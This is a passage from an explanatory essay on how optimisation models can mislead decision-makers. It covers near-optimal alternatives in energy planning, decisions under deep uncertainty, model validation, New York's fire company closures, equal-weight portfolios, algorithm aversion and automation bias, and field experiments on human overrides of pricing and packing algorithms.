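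It then argued that models of the costs and benefits of climate policy should not guide decisions. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Forum* (2015), Luis Tenorio and Amanda Hering agreed that using them this way was dangerous, but objected that the article offered no alternative and that paralysis would also be unwise. Another letter compared the climate to a train heading for an obstacle on the track. If the obstacle is big enough, people know the train will probably derail, even if they can't predict where each carriage will stop. Saltelli and his co-authors also thought there were strong reasons to act, so the dispute was mostly about whether detailed cost estimates help anyone decide how to act.

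### Plans that cost almost the same

After these tests, the user may still see only one plan. If people disagree about how to weigh the objectives, an analyst can instead show them the Pareto frontier, the set of all plans where improving one objective means making another worse. If the bus operator earns £50 for a suburban hour and £20 for an hour in the poor district, the frontier is a straight line from £5,000 profit and no hours in the poor district to £2,000 profit and 100 hours there.

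A frontier includes only the objectives that somebody put in the model. E. Downey Brill, who wrote the *Management Science* paper warning that analysts might discard the best plan for this reason, later developed a remedy with colleagues, called modelling to generate alternatives. The analyst first finds the lowest cost, f\*, and then adds a constraint that allows a slightly higher one:

f(x) ≤ (1 + ε) f\*

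With ε = 0.05, any plan that costs up to 5 per cent more than the cheapest plan is acceptable. The analyst drops cost as the objective and searches for the acceptable plans that differ most from one another, because some of them may be better on whatever the model omits. For the bus company, accepting 5 per cent less profit allowed anything from 20 to 27 hours in the poor district. This method looks for the extremes deliberately, whereas a solver that stops early might return any of these plans by chance.

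In *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, Neumann and Brown (2019) applied the method to a European electricity system. They divided the continent into 100 regions, simulated a year in two-hour steps, and used the model to calculate how much wind, solar, storage and transmission to build. The cheapest system with no greenhouse gas emissions cost €246 billion a year and got more than three-quarters of its electricity from wind. They then calculated the smallest and largest possible capacity of each technology at various levels of extra cost.

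| Extra cost | Per year | What the extra cost makes possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | €1.2 billion | About 200 GW more or less onshore wind, or 150 GW more or less offshore wind |
| 1% | €2.5 billion | A third less solar |
| 4% | €9.8 billion | No onshore wind |
| 7.5% | €18 billion | No offshore wind |
| 10% | €25 billion | No solar |

Half a per cent is much smaller than the likely error in any forecast of what turbines and cables will cost. Slightly different prices could therefore have produced a very different cheapest plan, so the exact mix in that plan is a poor guide to what Europe should build. If residents don't want turbines near their homes, their government can also see from the results that building no onshore wind anywhere in Europe would raise costs by only about 4 per cent. But that is almost €10 billion a year, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it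 is worth paying.

Every plan within 10 per cent of the lowest cost had more than 500 GW of wind capacity, some hydrogen storage and some new transmission lines. None of them needed batteries. These findings are probably more useful to a government than the lowest-cost plan, because they hold whichever of the plans it prefers.

Each row of the table is for giving up only one technology, so the rows can't be added together. At these costs, Europe can do without either onshore or offshore wind, but not without both. Neumann and Brown used a single set of prices and covered only electricity. They recommend combining their method with one that varies the prices. They also chose which technologies to minimise and maximise. They recorded how evenly each plan spread generation across regions, but didn't search for the most even plan, so a fairer one may exist at the same cost.

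*Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems* (2020) maps the boundary of the whole set of acceptable plans and then samples plans from inside it, so users can see which choices are possible together. Researchers have known since the 1970s that a problem can have many optimal or nearly optimal solutions, but power-system modellers have used them mainly for long-term planning, according to Viens, Skolfield and colleagues in *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (2025). They extend the idea to optimal power flow, the problem of how to run an existing network.

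### Futures nobody can predict

Sensitivity analysis usually needs a probability, or at least a range, for each input. Under deep uncertainty, people don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely each future is, or how to value the outcomes. Researchers at RAND developed robust decision-making for such cases. Analysts start with a few candidate plans and test each one in many possible futures, without assigning the futures probabilities. They then look for the conditions in which each plan fails, try to improve it, and test it again. They want a plan that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

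In an invented example, a town is choosing a sea wall. A plan's cost includes construction and flood damage, and its regret is the difference between that cost and the lowest possible cost in the same future.

| Plan | Sea rises a little | Sea rises moderately | Sea rises a lot | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low wall | £10m | £25m | £100m | £55m |
| High wall | £40m | £40m | £45m | £30m |
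| Low wall that the town can raise later | £15m | £28m | £55m | £10m |

The wall that the town can raise later is not the cheapest option in any of these futures, so a model optimised for any one of them would not select it. But it never costs over £10 million more than the cheapest option.

Even without probabilities, analysts still have to judge which futures to include. If they dismissed the largest rise as far-fetched and left it out, the low wall would be the best choice, with zero regret. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) recommends smaller models for this kind of work because they let researchers explore more futures. It adds that the most influential uncertainties may not fit in a model, in which case people have to discuss them in words.

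How to define the objective can be as uncertain as a physical quantity such as sea level. In *Rival Framings* (2017), Julianne Quinn and colleagues optimised the operation of the four largest reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin several times, using a different mathematical version of the goals each time. The reservoirs generate electricity, supply farms with water and protect Hanoi from floods. Minimising the expected damage from floods led to plans that produced more electricity and increased the risk of a catastrophic flood, even though it seems a sensible way to protect a city.

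For example, a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a flood that does £1 billion of damage has an expected cost of £1 million a year. A flood that does £20 million of damage once a decade has an expected cost of £2 million a year. Minimising expected damage therefore favours the first risk, although many residents would not choose it. Quinn and colleagues also found that objectives based on the worst case were unstable and represented the trade-offs poorly. The same caution applies to the largest-regret rule for the sea wall, which is also based on the worst case.

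Trying rival framings would have been useful for many of the models described earlier, and it takes little work if the modeller only has to change the objective and run the solver again. But the modeller can compare only the framings that somebody thinks of, and all of them share the model's decision variables.

### Models written by machines

Language models can now turn a written description of a problem into an optimisation model, so people can get an optimum without seeing the objective or constraints behind it. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports that only 21 to 31 per cent of failures are pure coding errors, which an error message would reveal. In most of the rest, the program runs normally but solves the wrong problem. *SemOPT* (2026) calls these semantic errors and lists misunderstood constraints, incorrect objectives and invalid assumptions among their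 causes. On problems that combined several requirements, a solver could solve 91.1 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2's models, but only 0.5 per cent of its models were correct. *NLData2Opt* (2026) also found that programs ran more often than they reached the correct objective value.

*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) traced essentially all the wrong answers in its basic tests to the translation from words into mathematics rather than to the solvers. In one set of tests on three language models, at least 83.8 per cent of the wrong answers broke a requirement of the original problem.

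ReLoop, an automatic test, works like a sensitivity analysis by changing the numbers in a constraint and checking whether the objective value changes. If it doesn't, the constraint may be missing. According to the survey, this raised the share of correct models from 22.6 to 31.1 per cent for Claude Opus. But the change to the constraint has to be large enough. In the three-food diet, the cheapest menu already supplies more than enough vitamin A, so raising the minimum slightly would not affect the cost, and the test would wrongly report that the constraint was missing.

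More recent language models probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the benchmarks measure whether a model matches a known correct answer, and a real request may not have one. If a council asks for a better bus service, a language model could write an error-free program that maximises profit. The council might see only a timetable labelled "optimal" and not know that profit was the objective.

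## How can an optimised result be checked against what happened?

A council that receives a bus timetable labelled "optimal" can check whether the program solved its model correctly, whether the model's predictions came true, and whether anyone is better off. A plan can pass one of these checks and fail the others.

The program is the easiest part to check. The bus company's plan, for example, puts 80 hours in the suburbs and 20 in the poor district. If s and p are the hours in each area, the profit in pounds is 50s + 20p, which equals 50(s + p) − 30p. The company has only 100 hours and must give the poor district at least 20, so no permitted plan can earn more than £5,000 − £600, or £4,400. The recommended plan earns exactly that, so it is optimal.

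The company has to compare the predicted £4,400 with its actual takings, because the proof doesn't show that the buses will earn that much. Modellers usually call this check "validation", and use "verification" for checking the program. Even if the prediction matches the takings, people in the poor district may still be unable to get to work, because the objective didn't include that. Often nobody is responsible for checking how the passengers are affected.

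### What a good fit can prove

In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, if "verify" means to prove it true. Proof needs a closed system, where symbols mean only what people define them to mean, and a model of nature always leaves something out. In their example, a writer promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but the writer is out because of a death in the family. The promise was honest but didn't allow for that. Finding the writer at home wouldn't prove that it was raining, just as a correct prediction doesn't prove the model true.

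Two different models can also fit the same data. In a simplified example, the level of water underground depends on how much rain soaks in and how easily the rock lets it through. If a modeller doubles both, the predicted water levels stay the same, but the water moves twice as fast. Both versions could match the levels measured in every well, yet one would predict that a leak from a waste store reaches the river in 100 years and the other in 50.

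A model's fit to past data is weak evidence that it will predict the future. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that re-examined groundwater models years later. None of the models had predicted accurately, typically because the modellers had misunderstood the system or had not foreseen how conditions would change.

Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, notes that some modellers call validation essential while others call it impossible. He resolves the disagreement by asking only that a model meet stated requirements for its intended use, which is close to what Parker later called adequacy for purpose. By this standard, a groundwater model that has correctly predicted water levels in wells for years could be valid for deciding where to dig a well, but not for predicting how fast a pollutant will travel.

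The two positions are closer than they seem. Oreskes and colleagues accept that successful predictions make a model more credible, especially if they are numerous and varied, and they want modellers to describe a fit as good, fair or poor instead of calling the model "validated". But analysts at Yucca Mountain proposed that a model need only be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues object that this leaves open whether the regulations themselves are adequate, and Rykiel's definition doesn't remove that objection.

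### The comparison nobody can observe

If weather forecasters give a 70 per cent chance of rain on each of 100 days, 70 of those days should be wet, give or take about five. If only 50 are, the forecasts are bad, and people can tell within months. A planner who gives a new dam a 70 per cent chance of paying for itself gets only one result, which is compatible with almost any forecast.

A plan's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the plan. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the effect may be unclear even when the result is clear. Comparing the result with earlier years is unreliable if other things changed at the same time, which is why the fall in deaths on the liver waiting list could not be credited to the score alone. Organisations may also call in modellers after an unusually bad year, when the next year would probably have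 been better anyway. The plan's own forecast isn't a reliable guide to the effect either, because the optimizer's curse tends to make it too favourable.

One way to check a result is to introduce the plan in some places before others, ideally choosing the places at random. Green and Kolesar (2004), in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*, describe an early pilot in New York. A simulation published in 1969 suggested that ambulances in one Brooklyn district would reach patients sooner if stationed at a garage near the demand rather than at the hospital. The city tried this in the district and later began to station ambulances at kerbsides.

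A trial is possible only if the client is willing to learn from it. In 1981 the mayor's office asked Green and Kolesar whether police could patrol with one officer in each car instead of two. They found that the city would need about 40 per cent more cars to answer calls as quickly, and worried that the radio system could not coordinate the extra cars when an officer needed help. They suggested a closely monitored trial in a few precincts, and senior police commanders agreed. The mayor's office, which wanted to claim savings before an election, refused and withheld part of Green and Kolesar's fee.

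Trials have technical limits too. If one district loses an ambulance, the neighbouring districts used for comparison may send theirs to help, so their own patients also wait longer. A small trial can miss effects that appear only when everyone adopts the plan. For example, the first hundred refugees an algorithm assigns to a town might find jobs, but the next thousand might not. Some projects, such as a dam, can't be tested by random assignment within a valley because they affect all of it.

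Rerunning a model on past data, known as hindcasting or backtesting, is cheaper and harms nobody. The analyst gives the model only what people knew at some earlier date and compares its predictions with what followed. The danger is that the analyst already knows what followed. Oreskes and colleagues describe hydrologists who tune a model on half of their data and test it on the other half. The model usually fails the test, so they tune it again, and the second half no longer provides an independent test.

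A plan may also create a situation unlike any in the past data. New York's police used a model to divide patrol cars among precincts, with a rough correction for calls that needed several cars. Such a correction can work well while cars are plentiful, but Green and Kolesar report that the model seriously underestimated delays after the city cut the force in the late 1970s. The police noticed this by comparing its predictions with actual delays, and they commissioned a better version.

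Writing predictions down in advance makes it harder to change the test after seeing the result. This takes almost no effort, but it doesn't supply the missing comparison, and people can avoid being proved wrong by making easy predictions.

### Britain's power stations with hindsight

*Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?* (Trutnevyte, 2016) used a model to find the cheapest way to supply the UK's electricity from 1990 to 2014, in five-year steps. The inputs were historical fuel prices, building costs and demand, as far as records allowed. Trutnevyte then applied the same prices to the power stations the UK actually built and compared the totals.

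| Discount rate | Extra cost of what the UK built, 1990–2004 | Extra cost, 1990–2014 | Range for 1990–2014 in 500 runs with varied inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5% | 5% | 16% | 13–23% |
| 8% | 5% | 12% | 9–17% |

Power companies rushed to build gas-fired stations in the 1990s, while the model's optimised result had fewer of these and more coal and nuclear plants. The model had perfect foresight, so its result reflected the rise in gas prices after 2000. Its capacity additions also stopped before demand fell in the 2008 recession, which no investor could have foreseen when planning a power station.

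Governments and the regulator also had aims that the model didn't include. The government had just privatised the industry, and the regulator wanted new companies to enter the market. It let regional electricity firms buy from new gas-fired stations and pass the cost on to customers, despite evidence that these stations could be more expensive than the plants they replaced. Later governments supported wind power to limit climate change. The model left out climate policy and the costs of air pollution and long-term nuclear waste storage.

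Some of the 16 per cent came from not knowing the future, some paid for competition and lower emissions, and some may have been wasted. The study's results can't separate these, so the figure isn't a measure of waste. The study does show that the cheapest plan was a poor prediction of what the country would do, even when the model was given nearly perfect information about prices.

Trutnevyte recommends looking at plans that cost slightly more than the minimum, as Neumann and Brown did for Europe. A set of 500 such plans included some that were much closer to the real system than the cheapest plan was. But Trutnevyte allowed extra costs of up to 23 per cent because that was the largest cost gap between the real system and the cheapest one, and nobody could have known that figure in 1990. Within that limit, the capacity of individual sources such as coal, gas and nuclear varied by 10 to 40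 gigawatts, in a system of roughly 100 gigawatts. The real system could hardly have fallen outside such wide ranges, so this is only a weak test of the method.

Later work has tried to model investors more realistically. *Long-term electricity market agent based model validation using genetic algorithm based optimization* (2020) simulates separate companies that invest with incomplete information, instead of a single planner who knows everything. The researchers tuned the companies' price expectations, and the model reproduced the UK's shift from coal to gas between 2013 and 2018. This is encouraging, but the fit is much weaker evidence than a correct prediction for years not used for tuning, because they tuned the model on the same period.

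### Optimised portfolios against equal shares

Investors get feedback almost as often as weather forecasters do, so some of the most thorough tests of optimisation come from finance. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) tested Markowitz's method and several refinements meant to reduce the effect of estimation errors. They used each of the 14 models to choose a portfolio from past returns, recorded how it performed over the next month, then repeated this month by month. They compared the results with those from simply investing equally in every asset.

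Across seven datasets, none of the 14 models consistently beat equal shares on the return for the risk taken, the guaranteed return that an investor would accept instead, or the amount of trading required. Optimisation is difficult because it requires so many estimates. With 25 assets, it needs 25 expected returns and 325 variances and covariances, while equal shares need no estimates. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that Markowitz's basic method would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, to beat equal shares with 25 assets.

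This result shows that optimisation did not consistently beat equal shares, which is a narrower finding than the common retelling that a simple rule beats a sophisticated one. Collins examines that broader claim in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*. Equal shares also depend on which assets someone chooses to list, which the rule does not specify. If the list contains nine technology companies and one government bond, equal shares put 90 per cent of the money in technology.

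Defenders of optimisation blame poor results on the estimates used. Benefits Canada, a publication for pension managers, argues that equal shares "fail to employ essential investment knowledge", and cites a paper called *In Defense of Optimization*. *In Defense of Optimization* mainly objects that the tests estimated future returns from a few recent years, which can produce expectations no sensible investor would hold. With longer records, or even simple but plausible guesses, the optimised portfolios usually did better. This is a good reason to keep using optimisation, although when the estimates are guesses, some of the improvement comes from the judgement of the person who made them.

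Researchers have also proposed many new rules that appear to beat equal shares. Li, in *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N*, retests 13 of them on many datasets, because a rule can look good on a few datasets that happen to suit it. This is another example of the optimizer's curse, with researchers choosing among methods instead of projects. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the original comparison and found that equal shares are still hard to beat. Anyone proposing an optimised plan can test it in the same way, by comparing it with a simple rule.

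### New York's fire stations

Fire alarms in New York rose from 116,000 a year in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while the fire department's resources stayed almost constant. In 1968 the city and RAND set up a research institute, whose analysts worked with the department until 1975. Green and Kolesar call response time the "key proxy" for the department's performance. Kolesar was one of the analysts, so their account is an insider's.

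Response time is a sensible thing to measure, because a small fire can become a large one within minutes. Kolesar and a colleague, Edward Blum, also found a simple formula for the average distance that firefighters travel:

distance = k × √(area / free companies)

A company is a crew with its vehicle, and it is free if it is not already dealing with an alarm. The constant k depends partly on the street layout.

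The formula shows why closures could fall on the districts with the most fires. In an invented example, two districts have the same area, and fire engines travel at the same speed in both. The crowded district has 16 free companies and an average travel time of 2 minutes, and the suburban district has 4 free companies and an average of 4 minutes. Closing one company adds 4 seconds to the average travel time in the crowded district and 37 seconds in the suburban one. Anyone trying to keep average travel times low would close a company in the crowded district, which probably had so many because it had so many fires.

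Two details could reverse that choice. If the crowded district has ten times as many fires, a 4-second delay at each one adds up to more lost time than a 37-second delay at each suburban fire. And if 12 of its 16 companies are out on a busy night, losing one of the four left adds 37 seconds there too.

In November 1972 New York disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and permanently moved seven others, according to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, an article about the joint project. Further rounds followed during the city's budget crisis. Green and Kolesar write that the models helped identify the least harmful changes, but that other considerations, "some overtly political", also played a part. They add that the analysis helped the city defeat lawsuits from the firefighters' union and residents.

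The best-known critics are the epidemiologists Deborah and Rodrick Wallace. In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017), an extract from their book, they explain that one model sorted districts into seven classes of hazard. A district with faster responses than others in its class could lose a fire company, and a later model helped choose which one. The measured response time ended at the street alarm box, but getting water onto a fire could take another two to ten minutes, or longer in a crowded tenement. The Wallaces wanted the city to judge its fire service by deaths, injuries, damage, and the risk that several fires at once would leave too few companies for the next.

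They also criticise the data. The analysts timed 2,000 journeys, but 11 of the 15 vehicles were in Lower Manhattan, and none belonged to an engine company, the kind that pumps water. Green and Kolesar reply, in effect, that the travel-time formula later held up in other cities. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) describes the model as validated, while the Wallaces call the models unvalidated. RAND had tested whether the model predicted travel times, but the Wallaces wanted to know whether travel times predicted what happened to people and buildings.

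Some of the analysts had the same concern. In a 1975 article, quoted by Thomson (2012) in the magazine *Fire Engineering*, they "presumed" that faster responses would save lives and property, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown". According to the Wallaces, the analyst Edward Ignall proposed in about 1972 to compare fire damage with the distance to the firehouse, using the department's records. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) examined this relationship in 115,000 building fires from 1968 to 1970. It estimated that 3 to 7 per cent of fires were already serious when the department sent out the first company. The fires all happened before the first closures, but the study appeared five years after those closures.

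### Did the closures burn the Bronx?

The Wallaces argue that the cuts set off an epidemic of fires and abandoned buildings in poor districts, and Joe Flood's book *The Fires* makes a similar case. *The Fires Next Time*, a review of the book in New Politics, repeats its claim that a neighbourhood with 836 buildings in 1970 had nine left in 1980. Wolfe checked this against the census in *Instances of Errors, Misrepresentations, Speculation and Analytic Deficiencies*, a rebuttal that defends the fire chief John O'Hagan. The area had 836 homes in 1970 and 1,009 in 1980, so the figure appears to be wrong. But Wolfe's own count confirms heavy losses elsewhere in the Bronx, where 38 of the 340 small census areas lost at least half of their homes.

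Wolfe also argues that RAND supplied measurements and was not present when the department made its decisions. This spreads responsibility more widely but doesn't improve the measure. The death rate calculated from her figures for fire deaths during O'Hagan's time depends heavily on what the deaths are divided by.

| Fire deaths | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per million residents | 23 | 37 |
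| Per 1,000 fires | 2.26 | 2.23 |
| Per 1,000 serious fires | 112 | 63 |

Deaths per serious fire, the reassuring figure in the last row, could fall even if the service got worse. If slower responses let more small fires become serious, the deaths would be divided by a larger number of fires. The first row includes every additional death, even those due to poverty, arson and decaying buildings, which the fire department didn't control.

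The evidence supports the charge that the response-time measure steered closures towards districts with many fires. The evidence on how many fires the closures caused is much weaker. Alarms had nearly doubled before the first closure, and nobody has observed how many fires the South Bronx would have had with every company still open. Fires were already spreading in many of the districts that lost companies, so comparing those districts with the rest of the city isn't enough. Because the closures came in several waves from 1972 onwards, a fairer test would compare districts that lost a company early with equally troubled ones that still had theirs.

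In 2003 the city closed six more companies, again with help from the model. The fire commissioner told the City Council that three months of data confirmed the model's prediction that protection would not materially worsen. When Green and Kolesar visited the department, they found that its version of the model no longer gave more weight to places with more fires. That weighting can determine which company closes, as the invented districts show. Nobody understood the old code well enough to restore it, so staff adjusted the results by hand.

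Thomson later mapped these six closures and 20 more that the department proposed in 2011. Of the 26, 21 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls. In good times the city adds companies where fires are common, which shortens response times there. Those short response times then make the same companies look expendable in bad times.

### What to write down before acting

Three months is long enough to measure response times, because companies answer alarms every day, but it is far too short to measure a change in deaths. Fires killed 310 people in New York in 1970, fewer than one for each company, so the areas served by six typical companies would have had about five deaths a year. A 20 per cent rise can be distinguished from chance only after about 100 expected events, which would take 20 years. If the same areas had 100 serious fires a year, one year would be enough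 to detect a 20 per cent rise in those fires.

Before closing a fire company, a department could therefore record:

- the response times it predicts for the district and its neighbours, weighted by the number of fires and with a margin of error
- the number of serious fires, and of people hurt or made homeless, that it expects if the closure does no harm
- several similar districts that will keep their companies, for comparison
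- the dates of the reviews, perhaps three months for response times and a year for serious fires, with a later one for slower effects such as people moving away
- the result that would make it reopen the company or change the objective, such as serious fires rising 20 per cent more than in the comparison districts.

The response times and the fires together indicate what needs to change.

| | Serious fires no worse than in similar districts | Serious fires clearly worse |
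| --- | --- | --- |
| Response times as predicted | Keep the plan and review it again later | Reopen the company and change the objective, because response time missed the harm |
| Response times longer than predicted | Correct the model, and ask whether response time matters as much as people assumed | Reopen the company and correct the model before judging the objective |

The department has to choose the threshold and the measure of harm before it sees any results, because afterwards anyone who wants to keep the savings can probably find a figure that improved, such as deaths per serious fire.

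## Do people follow models too readily, or not readily enough?

A fire department can write down in advance what would make it reopen a company, but its chief must first decide whether to close it. The model may select one company for closure when the chief, with thirty years of experience, would choose another. Psychologists have compared experts' judgments with formulas since the 1950s, and the formulas have usually been more accurate.

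### The case for the formula

Suppose a parole board wants to predict from a prisoner's file whether the prisoner will break the terms of release. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of combining the facts in the file. In the clinical method, an expert thinks them over informally, sometimes with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the prediction.

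In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed 20 comparisons of expert judgement and formulas in predicting outcomes such as parole violations and academic performance, and the formulas did better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and the experts in only 6 to 16 per cent. In the remaining studies the two performed about equally well, which is a reason to use the cheaper one.

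One advantage of a formula is consistency. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that had its underwriters price the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent, but the median difference was 55 per cent. The book separates the average error (bias) from the scatter around it (noise):

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

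If a surveyor's house valuations are £6,000 too high on average, with a standard deviation of £8,000, the typical error is £10,000. A rule that copied the surveyor's average habits, bias included, would have a typical error of £6,000.

A formula can therefore beat the expert it imitates. Yael Karlinsky-Shichor and Oded Netzer tested this at a company that sells to other businesses. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson*, they modelled each salesperson's past prices from facts such as material cost, order size and the client's identity. The models only applied the salespeople's own habits consistently, and their recommendations raised profits in a field experiment. The dissertation *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* adds that human judgement was still better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients, where past decisions are presumably a poor guide.

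All these comparisons need an outcome that everyone accepts as the right answer. A formula that predicts parole violations well doesn't determine how much risk justifies keeping someone in prison. Consistency doesn't correct a bad target either. Seven transplant centres making separate judgements might have made more mistakes than the liver score, but they probably wouldn't all have made the same mistake about younger patients.

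### Losing faith in a better forecaster

People often reject formulas even when the outcome isn't in dispute. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as an admissions officer and predict how well real business students had done. Participants saw the same eight facts about each student that a statistical model used, such as test scores and interview quality. Before the main task, some made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true results, some saw the model's forecasts and the true results, some did both, and some skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

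Participants who saw both sets of forecasts were wrong by an average of 27 percentile places, while the model was wrong by 23. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were much less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't. Across the paper's five experiments, 83 per cent of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. The pattern also appeared when participants ranked American states by airline passengers, where their errors were about twice as large as the model's.

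Dietvorst and colleagues explain this by how people react to mistakes. Seeing the model's errors reduced confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing a person's larger errors reduced confidence in the person in only one.

The experiment's definition of success was also a value judgement. It gave equal weight to grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the student's first employer, and promotions and pay rises two years later. An admissions officer who wanted to train people to run charities would have had a good reason to reject this model, however accurate it was. The participants had no such reason, because their bonus depended on predicting that mix.

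### Trusting the label, and missing the error

The phrase "algorithm aversion" suggests a general dislike, which is not what the experiments found. As Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out, participants who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than themselves. Logg and colleagues then ran experiments in which people made an estimate, received advice and made a second estimate. They measured how far people moved:

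weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average guess of participants in an earlier study. The researchers described it either as other people's estimate or as an algorithm's output, and both were true because an algorithm had averaged the earlier guesses. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore move, on average, to 152 in the first case and 149 in the second.

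The preference also appeared when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how a stranger would judge a possible date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the dating result, and on average the researchers expected the opposite.

The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so the algorithm's estimate was almost perfect, yet even the people who favoured the algorithm moved less than halfway towards it. They trusted it more than they trusted other people, but still too little. National security professionals who regularly make forecasts gave the algorithm even less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

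People can also rely on a machine too much. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor the instruments in a simulated cockpit, some of them with an automated aid that occasionally failed. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, students took it in about 65 per cent of cases. Psychologists call both kinds of error automation bias.

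Experience reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82 and 46 per cent of the time. Not every error was due to the advice, since some radiologists would no doubt have misread a few of those images without it.

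These findings are compatible because the participants learned about errors in different ways. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the true answer after each practice forecast, which made the model's mistakes obvious. The students in the cockpit had to discover the aid's mistakes themselves while busy with other tasks. People seem to overreact to errors that someone shows them and to overlook errors they would have to look for. Logg's participants saw no errors, and they started out assuming that an algorithm's advice is better than a stranger's.

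Managers can follow an optimised plan too readily or not readily enough, because a company's accounts soon show that a profit forecast was wrong but do not show what the objective left out. They may therefore abandon a model that forecasts better than they do, and keep one whose objective omits something important.

### Overrides at work

Companies have good reason not to let algorithms set prices unsupervised. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention thousands of products that went on sale for a penny, which cost some small vendors up to £100,000, and a textbook priced at $23 million. Two sellers' programs had set the textbook's price by tracking each other. One charged 0.9983 times its rival's price and the other 1.2706 times, so each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent. Starting from $100, the price would reach $23 million in about 52 rounds.

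These prices, like the 500 gallons of vinegar, were errors that anyone would have caught. It is less clear whether people improve on recommendations that look reasonable. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested this at a car parts retailer where merchants could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides cut profitability by 5.77 per cent overall. The merchants did worse than the tool on mature and declining products, but better on products whose sales were still growing. A likely reason is that a new product has little sales history for the tool to learn from.

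Every week, an optimisation model at the online fashion retailer Zalando sets a discount of between 0 and 70 per cent for each product in each country, to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Managers who specialise in one type of clothing can then lower the price further. They may know about a trend that isn't in the data yet, but they choose a single discount for all countries, while the model sets a different one for each. In two experiments reported in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) blocked some of these overrides at random.

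The first covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. To limit the commercial risk, the researchers included only the half of the overrides that looked worst when they compared the profit margin the company forecast at the manager's price with the margin it forecast at the model's price. The second covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and blocked overrides whether they looked good or bad. The table shows how blocking overrides affected the products concerned.

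| | Overrides that looked worst | All overrides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | up 30% | up 14% |
| Sales | down 65% | down 39% |
| Revenue | down 60% | down 38% |
| Profit | up 237% | no clear change |

The 237 per cent looks dramatic because the baseline was small. With the overrides in place, one half of these products would have made a profit on average and the other half a loss. The second experiment is more informative about overrides in general. The average effect on profit was unclear because good and bad overrides cancelled out, and blocking the half with the better predicted margins reduced profit.

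Huelden and colleagues therefore suggest allowing only the promising overrides. This uses the managers' knowledge without accepting all their decisions, but the company's forecasts determine which overrides count as promising. A manager who has noticed something the forecasts miss may still be blocked. Both experiments were also short, so they may understate the value of discounts that clear stock before the end of a season.

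Workers' overrides can also reveal something the objective leaves out. At the warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, an algorithm tells packers which box to use and how to arrange the items, and it concentrates on filling the box. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, which took extra time. Sometimes they knew of a better solution, and sometimes they took a larger box because the prescribed arrangement was too awkward.

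The researchers changed the algorithm instead of telling packers to obey it. They predicted which packages would make packers switch to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised trial, packers switched boxes for 23.8 per cent of these packages, compared with 29.5 per cent under the old algorithm, and their average packing time was 4.5 per cent shorter. The old algorithm had treated tight packing as having no drawback because it didn't count the packer's effort.

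These experiments measure overrides by profit or packing time, which is similar to the model's objective. By that standard, a merchant who keeps a slow-selling brake part in stock so that a stranded driver can get home has made a bad override. The results show how well people pursue the company's objective, but not whether an override was right for a reason the company doesn't measure.

### Can better design make people check?

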